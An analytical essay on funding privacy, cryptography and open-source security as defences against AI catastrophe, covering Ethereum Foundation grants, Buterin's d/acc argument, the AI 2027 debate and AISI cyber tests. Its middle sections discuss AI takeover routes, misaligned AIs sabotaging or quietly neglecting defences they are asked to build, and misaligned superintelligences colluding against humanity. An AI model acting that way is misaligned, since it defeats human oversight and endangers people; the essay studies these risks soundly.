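The Ethereum Foundation has given more to applied cryptography than any AI safety funder in the ledger. It spent $7.6 million on applied zero-knowledge work in 2022 and $14.8 million in 2023, according to its *Report* (2024). The 2023 figure alone is not far below the $17.6 million that Coefficient Giving has given for privacy technology and cryptography since 2022. That figure excludes the Foundation's more theoretical cryptography, which it counted under core protocol research. It also excludes grants to organizations such as 0xPARC, which supports work on homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, because the Foundation put them in another category.

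Much of the applied money went to an in-house unit called PSE. PSE's *Our Mission* traces the unit back to 2018, when it began trying to put zero-knowledge proofs into practice. Its projects included MACI, a voting system that discourages bribery by preventing voters from proving how they voted. In 2025 the unit renamed itself Privacy Stewards for Ethereum and moved from exploring cryptography to solving particular privacy problems. PSE warned in its roadmap that without strong privacy, Ethereum could become the backbone of global surveillance.

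The Foundation closed PSE as a separate unit the following year. In June 2026 it parted with 54 people, about a fifth of its staff, and reorganized the rest. The Ethereum Foundation's *The EF’s new structure* (2026) still lists privacy among the guarantees the protocol must provide. Buterin said the number of people working on zero-knowledge technology need not fall, since researchers would move from broad exploration to building privacy and scaling into Ethereum. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, regretted the loss of the team but noted that the Foundation's privacy wallet, Kohaku, would continue.

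This change matters more to outsiders than to Ethereum's users. Engineers working to a blockchain's roadmap will solve the blockchain's problems first, so an exploratory team is more likely to produce something that a hospital or an AI auditor can use.

The Foundation's 2026 grants include both kinds of work. It awarded $9,856,014 in the first quarter (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) and $5,502,930 in the second (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). The two lists have 127 entries, of which 41 are for privacy, cryptography, zero-knowledge proofs or decentralized identity, with only one in the identity category. The Foundation doesn't give amounts for individual projects, so these 41 entries, about a third of the total, may represent much more or less than a third of the money.

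Several of the grants could help people who don't use blockchains. Two in the second quarter support private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch a record from a database without revealing to the server's operator which record it was. Ethereum wallets need this because whoever runs the server that looks up balances can work out which accounts belong together, but a patient looking up a disease also has reason to keep the query private. Another grant went to the Open Anonymity Project, which aims to let people pay for online services, starting with AI models, without the provider linking their requests to them. The customer's software creates a token and disguises it before the provider signs it. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a token the provider has never seen. The provider can later confirm that the token was paid for without learning who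 paid.

Other grants are much more specific to Ethereum. Eight of the eleven zero-knowledge entries in the second quarter helped four teams move the work of proving Ethereum's blocks from rented cloud servers to machines on their own premises. This makes the network less dependent on cloud companies, but it doesn't give an AI auditor a better proof system. Much of the Foundation's formal verification work checks Ethereum's own programs, but one project aims to prove that a zero-knowledge system correctly carries out the instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design that can run all sorts of software.

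### What happens as the Foundation spends less?

The Foundation spent about 15 per cent of its remaining funds each year before 2026 and wants to cut that to about 5 per cent after 2030, according to The Defiant's *Ethereum Foundation Cuts Budget 40% in Sweeping Restructuring*. It had $970 million in October 2024. Five per cent of that would be about $49 million a year, a little over a third of what it spent in 2023. If applied zero-knowledge work kept its 2023 share of the budget, it would get around $5.3 million a year. The Foundation's emphasis on privacy could raise that share, but the total budget could shrink if the price of ETH stays low.

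Trent Van Epps, who used to coordinate work at the Foundation, has warned of a possible funding gap of $30 million a year. That is about what the Foundation would award in grants in a year at its early 2026 rate. The gap covers Ethereum's client teams (the programmers who maintain the network's software), researchers and coordinators, so not all of it is a shortage in privacy or cryptography. An AI safety funder that filled it would mostly be paying for blockchain maintenance.

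Blockchain projects also fund work on zero-knowledge proofs, and some have large treasuries. In October 2024, ZKsync, a network that uses these proofs to handle Ethereum transactions more cheaply, held $273 million. Ethereum projects together held $22.2 billion, though most of this was in their own tokens, whose price would probably drop if they sold a lot at once. These projects need fast, cheap proofs, and every improvement lowers their costs, so a philanthropist who funds faster proofs in general may just save a blockchain company some money. Proofs about AI training or audits are a better use of philanthropic money, because blockchain companies have less reason to pay for them.

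Relying on Ethereum's donors is also risky because they all become poorer when the price of ETH falls. Crypto made up 81 per cent of the Foundation's treasury in October 2024, nearly all of it ETH, and Buterin's 2026 commitment was also in ETH. A privacy project's grant from the Foundation and its gift from Buterin may therefore both be at risk at the same time. Donors with ordinary investments could help by giving when ETH is down, even if the field looks well funded when the price is high.

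### Governments and science foundations

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund pays to maintain open-source software that much of the economy depends on. Shortly before it became the Sovereign Tech Agency, the fund had received 500 applications totalling €114 million, according to heise online's *More than funding*. It had provided €23.5 million, and the government planned to raise the figure to €29 million in the next federal budget. The average request was €228,000, which is small compared with the AI safety grants in the ledger.

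The difference between requests and funding, about €90 million, is the best available sign of a shortage in open-source security, but it doesn't measure the shortage. Some applications were probably weak, and some applicants may have found money elsewhere or asked for more than they needed. But some maintainers who work in their spare time may not have heard of the fund or had time to apply. The requests also covered open-source maintenance in general, and only some of that work improves security.

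More public money could follow. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published an Open Source Strategy as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for free software, welcomed it but said its success would depend on binding rules and long-term funding. According to FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), the EU spends about €264 billion a year on IT products and services, most of them proprietary. A tenth of one per cent of that would provide €264 million a year for maintaining open-source software, roughly nine times what Germany planned for its fund. Governments could therefore close most of this gap with a tiny share of what they already spend. That may be a reason for philanthropists to fund lobbying rather than maintenance, but the software will still need maintaining until any public money arrives.

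Digital identity, by contrast, already gets substantial government funding. Germany's 2026 budget has €162 million for the EU identity wallet and related services, according to heise online's *Bundestag Approves 4.47 Billion Euros for Digital Ministry in 2026*. That one-year sum is more than nine times Coefficient's total for privacy technology and cryptography. A philanthropist could add very little to the basic work of building such wallets, but a small grant might still pay for work the government's contractors have less reason to do, such as an independent check on whether shops and issuers can track a wallet's owner.

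Science foundations sometimes pay for privacy technology because it helps researchers. In 2021 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science and economics, gave $648,000 to support OpenMined for two years. The grant came from an economics programme and supported software, free courses and a community of nearly 12,000 people, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Open Collective Foundation* (2021).

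Sloan's grant paid for the organization's core operations, which the later AI safety grants were not intended to cover. Those grants total 26 times as much as Sloan's, but nearly all of the money is for testing and auditing AI. So although the organization has more money than it did in 2021, a researcher who wants better general tools for medical data may not have benefited proportionally.

Other public bodies fund work in the same areas. The Open Technology Fund supports tools against censorship and surveillance, mainly with money from the US government. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, makes small grants for open internet technology, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports research on mathematical guarantees for AI. The table at the end of this section leaves out their budgets, so it understates public funding.

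### Companies and usage credits

Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, both part of the Linux Foundation, pool companies' contributions to open-source security, partly to get around the free-rider problem. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can contribute cash or credits for using their models.

Cash and credits are hard to compare. Suppose an AI company gives a library's two maintainers $100,000 in credits and $10,000 in cash. The maintainers might use the credits to find fifty flaws in a week, but they would then have to confirm each one, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break other people's programs. The cash would fund only a few weeks of that work. The company also values credits at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what running the model costs. Reporting the gift as $110,000 would wrongly suggest that the maintainers could hire someone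 for a year.

The Ethereum Foundation already pays for AI searches of this kind. Its second-quarter grants fund 52 AI-powered scans of Ethereum software over a year from one supplier and 25 from another. Ethereum's client teams employ programmers who can deal with the results, but a volunteer who maintains an old compression library may have no such help, and more scanning could leave them with a longer list of known but unrepaired flaws.

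The table below leaves out company contributions, both cash and credits. If companies now pay maintainers a lot in cash, the shortage in open-source security is smaller than it appears from the German figures.

### Is d/acc short of money?

Gitcoin, a platform that distributes donations to open-source projects, thinks d/acc as a whole is underfunded. Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that d/acc "has a funding problem" and complained that nobody had mapped the field comprehensively, checked which projects really favour defence, or built a system for sending money to the best ones. They proposed a body to vet projects and combine philanthropy with venture capital.

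The funding figures support only part of this. Zero-knowledge proofs have received tens of millions of dollars from the Ethereum Foundation and blockchain projects, and digital identity has a government budget. Gitcoin's own market map, which Owocki had published five weeks earlier, described digital infrastructure as comparatively mature and physical defences as underdeveloped. If so, the shortage is mostly in areas such as decentralized energy and manufacturing, which are not among the technologies considered here.

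The complaint about vetting is stronger. The Ethereum Foundation chooses work that suits Ethereum, Buterin chooses what interests him, and Germany's fund supports software that the German economy uses. None of them is responsible for judging which of a privacy library, an identity wallet or an open chip would prevent the most harm. Owocki and Schmachtenberger suggest asking whether each project's technology will work, whether it will stay defensive once people use it, and whether it can support itself. An AI safety funder would have to ask much the same questions.

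Gitcoin has an interest in the answer. It has distributed over $60 million through its matching system, and the proposed body would be a natural extension of its business. The two authors said nobody else was positioned to create that body, and they wanted the Ethereum ecosystem to be the main funder. Less than three months later, the Ethereum Foundation confirmed that it would finance fewer large projects outside Ethereum. Buterin's personal money may make up for some of this, but the authors warned that a defensive technology with a single funder is fragile.

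### What remains unpaid

The sums in the table don't show where more money would do the most good. A field with a small budget may need little more, and a well-funded field can still have cheap, useful projects that nobody funds. The unfunded work in the last column is mostly inferred from what each payer has reason to support, since only the German fund gives a figure for unmet requests.

| Field | Main payers | Yearly scale | What remains unpaid |
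|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Ethereum Foundation, blockchain projects | $14.8 million from the Foundation for applied work in 2023, now probably less | Proofs with no use on a blockchain, such as those for AI audits |
| General-purpose privacy tools | Ethereum Foundation, Buterin, Sloan in 2021 | Perhaps $7 million from Buterin, if he spends $35 million over five years and all of it goes here | Exploratory research and long-term upkeep outside Ethereum, amount unknown |
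| Decentralized identity | European governments | €162 million in Germany alone in 2026 | Little basic construction, possibly independent privacy checks |
| Open-source security | Sovereign Tech Agency, companies | €29 million planned in Germany when the fund became an agency, company money not counted | At most about €90 million of the German requests, plus maintainers who never applied |
| Formal verification | Ethereum Foundation for its own software, Coefficient Giving through Theorem | No separate figure | Proofs for ordinary libraries that no blockchain or AI company depends on enough to pay for |

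## Why do d/acc advocates call these tools safety goods?

The shortages in privacy tools and open-source security matter to an AI safety funder only if fixing them would make a catastrophe less likely. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) gives a general reason to think it might: some technologies can limit the harm that others do. Buterin has since developed a more specific argument about how an AI might take over the world and what could stop it.

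### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To take over the world, an AI would have to hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another.
2. People can make each of these routes much harder.
3. Defences that need no trusted central authority keep working if that authority is incompetent, hostile or under an attacker's control.
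4. Building such defences therefore lowers catastrophic AI risk.

Buterin listed the routes in the January 2025 essay and matched each one with a kind of defence. He made his fullest case for the second premise six months later, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens in 2030 and then activates them with a chemical spray.

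In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) thinks technologies now under development could foil such an attack. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people could cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. One person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out because each case would lead to less than one new case on average. But Buterin's range runs from about 10-fold to 20-fold, and with a 10-fold reduction each measles case would still infect 1.5 people, so the disease would keep spreading.

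He doesn't think the defences have to work perfectly. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from trying. This deterrence gives no protection against a human group that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards.

Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end, because developers can run the same bug-finding AI as attackers and fix their code before releasing it. In September 2026 he still said that cybersecurity naturally favours defence, but only if the industry changes how it builds software, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*.

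To counter persuasion, Buterin wants more varied sources of information and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone. He admits that not everyone would adopt such tools in time, but thinks protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions might be enough.

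These defences depend on one another. By Buterin's account, protection against a plague requires not only medical measures but also local control of physical security, computers the AI can't immediately hack, and a public that the AI hasn't talked out of defending itself. If each of these four has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 41 per cent. Raising computer security alone to 95 per cent increases that to 49 per cent. If the other three were already at 95 per cent, the same improvement would raise the total from 69 to 81 per cent. Money for software security therefore buys more protection when other funders are paying for the other defences, such as air filters.

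The third premise explains why d/acc isn't just a plan for stronger national defences. Buterin argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and gives the example of the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. A powerful AI could also take over a central defence system and use it to attack. Many of his followers seem to share his distrust. In 2023 Buterin asked them whether they would rather see a dangerous technology in the hands of a monopolist or delayed by ten years. On three platforms, and with three different candidates for the monopolist, they voted overwhelmingly for delay. (People who follow the founder of Ethereum are hardly a random sample.)

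The first premise is the hardest to defend. Buterin acknowledges that his arguments about disease do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize). An AI might also never need to attack, if companies and governments hand it their factories and armies because it runs them well. If Buterin counts that as persuasion, a defence against persuasion would have to stop people trusting a product that has worked so far, which is much harder than checking a suspicious message.

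### Which premises do the technologies rely on?

Open-source security is the only one of the four technologies that directly blocks one of the three routes. The others mostly help people build or use defences without giving a central authority more power.

| Technology | Route it affects | Premises it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source security, including formal verification | Hacking | 1 and 2, and to a lesser extent 3, since closed software can also be secure |
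| Privacy-enhancing technology | Plague, indirectly, by making people more willing to share health data | Mainly 3, and 2 if other people build the detectors and vaccines |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | None directly, though they can support checks on data or software | Mainly 3 |
| Decentralized identity | Persuasion, by helping to tell people from bots | 1 and 2 for identity checks, 3 for decentralizing them |

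A government could get early warning of an outbreak without cryptography by ordering everyone's virus detector to send names and locations to a central database. Privacy tools add something if people would refuse to take part in that system, or if officials would misuse the records. Buterin makes the first point about biotechnology in general, writing that people often share information only when they are confident it will serve a single purpose. He doesn't estimate how many people would refuse without privacy tools, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

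Buterin also sees a use for cryptography in AI itself. In February 2026 he called for ways to use AI models privately and to verify their behaviour, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). Private use protects people from the companies that run the models, and possibly from an AI that would use their secrets to manipulate them, but it doesn't stop an AI from hacking a power station.

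A funder who mainly fears a misaligned AI, and trusts governments to handle defence, therefore has a reason to support open-source security but much less reason to support the other three. Someone who fears that a small group will seize power has more reason to support those three, because in that case the central authority may be the attacker.

All the cryptographic tools also depend on the underlying mathematics staying hard to break. Buterin has warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private messages (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). If that happened, the privacy tools might fail just when the AI became dangerous.

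### Short timelines, and what regulation is for

In January 2025 Buterin described the objection to his first essay that he found most compelling. People in AI safety argued that the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but that AI might match humans within three years and reach superintelligence, far beyond any human's ability, three years later. On that schedule, they said, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and governments have to slow down the dangerous kind. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

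Buterin had been more relaxed in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. He put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8 or 9 per cent, down from about 10, partly because AI had improved more slowly than many people expected. But by November 2026, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he was describing rapid progress and thought nobody should have more than medium confidence about what comes next.

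He answered the objection by saying that regulation should allow time to build defences. One method is to impose legal liability on the people who use, run or develop an AI, and perhaps also on the owners of equipment that it hijacks. A hospital that could be sued after an AI used its servers in an attack would have a stronger reason to secure them. Liability could also reduce the free-rider problem in shared software. If it raised one company's expected loss from a flawed library above the cost of an expert review, that company would pay for the review even if nobody else contributed.

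If liability proved too weak, Buterin would favour the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, for example with chips that stop working unless international bodies keep approving them. He considers both methods stopgaps, arguing that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. A pause would therefore only postpone the danger unless it was used to build new defences, which might come too late without it.

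Buterin still favoured slowing superintelligence in July 2025, but he has apparently become more pessimistic about the chances of doing so. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reported in November 2026 that he considers trying to slow AI hopeless. He still welcomes narrower delays. In October he praised the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he said the world needs as much time as possible to review old code and formally verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrive. He also thought restricting what a model can do was much less harmful than restricting who may use it.

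### The exchange over AI 2027

Buterin's main complaint about *AI 2027* was that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he wrote, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He wanted society to "armor the sheep" by making victims harder to hurt, rather than "hunt down all the wolves" by giving one dominant power enough surveillance to catch every attacker.

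Kokotajlo (2025) posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, with a reply, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a single dominant AI would be dangerous, that hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. He also preferred armour to hunting down attackers where both were possible, but said that sometimes there is no choice and that people should judge case by case. Societies send the police after murderers, for example, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thought superintelligence was a similar case. The world might survive misaligned weaker AIs, but the most powerful ones had to be aligned.

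The comparison with murder works better for some defences than for others. Body armour and air filters are expensive because each person needs their own, but a repair to a shared software library costs almost nothing to copy. Police also depend on being stronger than the murderer, and no police force would be stronger than a misaligned superintelligence. That supports Kokotajlo's claim that the strongest AIs must be aligned, but it doesn't show what people should do if alignment fails, when defences like these may be all they have.

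Kokotajlo objected to relying on AI to make the defences. In his scenario, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal personal assistants would not exist. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, made a more general objection. He argued that AI systems will be developing the defences by the time they are needed, and in the scenario all the best systems belong to the same hostile coalition. They could fail to produce a defence that would block the takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Demski doubted that more companies would help much, because they would all train their systems on similar data with similar methods. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans could foresee, which is also an objection to the first premise.

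Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could advance, replied that sabotage would risk exposure. The company's staff could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that they would notice. He pointed out that OpenAI does little to develop rules that would limit its own power, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intent, because people don't agree on what it should be doing. An AI could likewise show off many defensive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built.

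Demski's objection is strongest for defences that are hard to test, such as a new vaccine or an assistant that gives political advice. It applies less to formal verification, because a small program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the discussion, thought even this would fail against a superintelligence, which could exploit errors in the proof checker or lead people to misunderstand what the proof showed. That may be right about a superintelligence, but with weaker systems people can still examine the checker and the specification, which is a reason to do the work now.

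The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he had not read Buterin's essay, challenged people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI. Some users had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of their delusions and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that governments had not even shut down risky virus research after Covid.

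Yudkowsky's examples are evidence that defences won't appear by themselves. Buterin agrees, so he wants philanthropists to pay for them. If useful defences are missing because nobody profits from making them, Yudkowsky's point supports funding them. But the Covid example suggests that governments may ignore a danger even after millions of deaths, and a grant to develop a tool can't make governments use it.

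The two sides also disagreed about how much of a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra work of alignment to set that company back more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month lag might be fine because large-scale physical infrastructure would take years to build. He concluded that the world would be much safer if even one laboratory solved alignment, and that governments should not merge all the laboratories into a single project.

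Davidson's reply is persuasive if the AI needs its own factories, robots and power stations before it can do without people. An AI that killed everyone before building these might soon lose its electricity. But slow construction also delays the air filters and sensors, while a pathogen can spread in weeks, and a terrorist group wouldn't have to wait for robot factories before releasing one.

### The break with the Future of Life Institute

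The same disagreement reached one of the established AI safety organizations in March 2026, when Buterin publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* gives his account of the 2021 donation. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of its supply as a publicity stunt, and the price then rose until his coins were worth over $1 billion on paper. He expected a crash, so he quickly sold some and gave the proceeds away, then split the rest between an Indian Covid charity and the institute. Because the market for the coin was so thin, he expected the institute to get far less than the roughly $500 million it raised.

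Buterin said the institute had won him over with a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks and included work on peace and better public reasoning. The institute later moved towards political and cultural campaigning. By his account, it justified the change by saying that advanced AI was much closer than in 2021 and that somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying money. He feared that large, well-funded political campaigns would provoke a backlash and lead to authoritarian and fragile solutions.

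His example of a fragile solution was a safeguard built into an AI model or a DNA synthesis machine to make it refuse dangerous requests. He said people can easily get around such safeguards, and governments might then ban open-source AI or put one approved company in charge. He preferred to make society safer in a world where dangerous tools exist, and pointed to the roughly $40 million he had committed to secure hardware and other defensive technology. Although he disagreed with some of the institute's politics, he praised its "pro-human AI" declaration, which had support from across the political spectrum (Malwa, 2026).

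Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, replied that it also backs secure chips and formal verification. The grant ledger supports his claim about chips, showing that the institute contributed $1 million to the 2024 round on hardware guarantees. That is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, though the institute's full grant list may include much more. The two sides therefore seem to disagree more about how much to spend on these technologies compared with campaigning than about which ones are worth having.

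Buterin's criticism of safeguards is most convincing for open models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and fix weaknesses. Even a weak safeguard may buy time, which was Buterin's reason for praising Moonshot AI seven months later. Leaving dangerous skills out of the training data is at least harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse.

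His case against political campaigns is weaker, because some of his own proposals need them. Governments would have to agree on any system that could shut down most of the world's AI chips, and persuading them would take the kind of large, coordinated effort he distrusts. His pause would apply to every country and army equally, which makes it less likely to entrench a single company, but someone would still have to lobby for it.

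### When does the argument hold?

Buterin's argument depends on three conditions: several AIs must be competing, the takeoff must be slow enough, and people must have installed the defences beforehand. (A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.)

Competition matters because, Buterin says, defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore opposes "Plan C", in which safety-minded companies race to build dangerous AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his argument that if several companies tried this, each would begin to treat the others' progress as a threat. He would rather spread defensive AI so widely that nobody has a decisive advantage.

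But competition isn't enough if every competitor is misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and split the gains. One commenter suggested that an AI might instead side with humans for a larger share. Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce the deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. At least one of the strong AIs therefore has to be trustworthy, so d/acc complements alignment research rather than replacing it. Buterin also supports alignment work, except where it makes AI more capable.

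Whether a lead in AI capabilities helps defenders depends on whether the leading models are aligned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimated that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, whose weights anyone can download. He argued that if the closed models are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, defenders get six months to prepare. Kokotajlo feared a lead of the same length because in his scenario the misaligned AI is ahead.

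The speed of takeoff determines how much advantage a six-month lead gives. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If two AIs double in capability every six months and one is six months ahead, the leader will always be twice as capable as the other.

Now suppose that each AI does the research that improves it, so its growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. Its capability then follows the formula 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. No real system would get that far, but the formula shows how the gap changes on the way. A rival six months behind follows the same curve with T six months later. The leader is 1.25 times as capable as its rival two years before T, twice as capable six months before, and seven times as capable one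 month before. A sudden breakthrough would be worse still, since the first AI to make it might find all the later breakthroughs before anyone else could respond.

People need to install defences before AI takeoff, because a fast takeoff leaves no time to do so and a misaligned AI may sabotage whatever people ask it to build. Finished software can reach millions of computers in days, but air filters, new chips and identity systems take years to roll out.

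d/acc is more likely to work against misuse by a small group than against a misaligned superintelligence, because the attackers would probably have an older or weaker AI than the defenders, and the defenders' best systems would not be working against them. But the tools have to be in use when the attack comes, so a grant that pays for a prototype but not for its adoption would leave people as exposed as before.

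## Would more secure open-source software reduce catastrophic AI risk?

Better open-source security would probably lower the risk of a catastrophe that depends on hacking. It could also help developers keep AI agents inside test systems. But the main constraint is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software, and it knew of fixes for only 629. Paying people to fix flaws and get the fixes installed would therefore help more than paying them to find more flaws. More secure software would not stop an AI that already has permission to do the damage.

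### How a flaw spreads and a repair follows

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. A company that makes a booking system for hospitals might take its web server, encryption and image handling from free libraries, which may in turn contain other libraries. A flaw in one library ends up in every product built on it, including products whose makers don't know they use that library. One flaw in ImageMagick, a free image-processing program, can reach 18 or more other packages, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

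When someone finds a flaw in an open-source library, they report it privately to the maintainers, who write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. The maintainers then release a new version, usually with a public warning. Each organization that uses the library has to notice the warning, test the new version and install it.

The security company Tuskira tracked flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, found in spring 2026. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but it took an estimated three to five months after the report for a fix to be running inside a company, according to Help Net Security. Companies often spend two to six weeks on testing alone, because a fix that checks incoming data more strictly may reject data their customers rely on.

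Installing a software fix can cost far more than writing it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes an estimate by IBM and Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that helps Java programs exchange data. If 285,000 business applications needed the fix, engineers would spend 5.7 million hours installing it, or 20 hours per application, at a cost of $712.5 million ($125 an hour). IBM and Red Hat sell this kind of help, so they have a reason to estimate high, but even a tenth of that sum would exceed most philanthropic budgets. A donor could more easily pay maintainers to issue small fixes for old versions, so that users don't have to upgrade everything at once.

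Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. But Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to install a critical repair, a Red Hat manager estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). Until they install it, they may be in more danger than before it was published.

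### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor (a secret way into a computer) in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Alex Stamos, a computer scientist quoted by Synopsys, said the attacker would have had a master key to hundreds of millions of computers if nobody had noticed.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the operation back to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, followed by others. In spring 2022 other accounts, probably fakes, began complaining that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and should hand over the project. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He came to rely on Jia Tan, who by the end of 2022 could change the code directly. On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing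 the backdoor.

The XZ backdoor survived for 33 days. Andres Freund, a database developer who said he was not a security analyst, found it by accident while investigating a slow response on a test version of Linux, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. Debian, a major version of Linux, withdrew the affected release the day he reported the backdoor. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that by then the code had reached some test versions and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which takes in new releases continuously, but that apparently nobody had exploited it.

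Money would have been most useful in 2022, when a donor could have paid perhaps $150,000 a year for a second maintainer with a verified identity and work history. Collin would then not have needed to depend on a stranger. A patient attacker could have applied for the paid job, so the donor would also have needed to require that two people approve every release.

There were also later chances to catch the backdoor. The release package contained a file that was missing from the project's public source code. This is common in other projects, so the file aroused no suspicion, but a paid team that rebuilt important packages from source would have had reason to question it. Red Hat's versions of Linux also began showing memory errors on 4 March, which Jia Tan covered up with a false explanation. Someone paid to investigate those errors might have found the backdoor three weeks before Freund did.

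The case complicates the usual advice to install updates faster. The backdoor arrived in an update, and most users were safe because their version of Linux had not yet adopted that update. Installing updates quickly is a good defence against known flaws, but it is dangerous when nobody has independently checked the release.

### What AI can now do for attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that by May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a simulated attack on industrial controls in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI therefore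 warned that the results did not show how AI would perform against defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

A harder test followed in December. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. A model solved the test the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run took 15.4 hours.

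AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' own protections. No human defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization. AISI still regards the result as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human guide could improve it.

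A more important limitation for open-source security is that the models' goal was to control Windows machines, and Windows is proprietary. The test shows that attacks are getting cheaper, but it can't show how many of them more secure open-source libraries would prevent.

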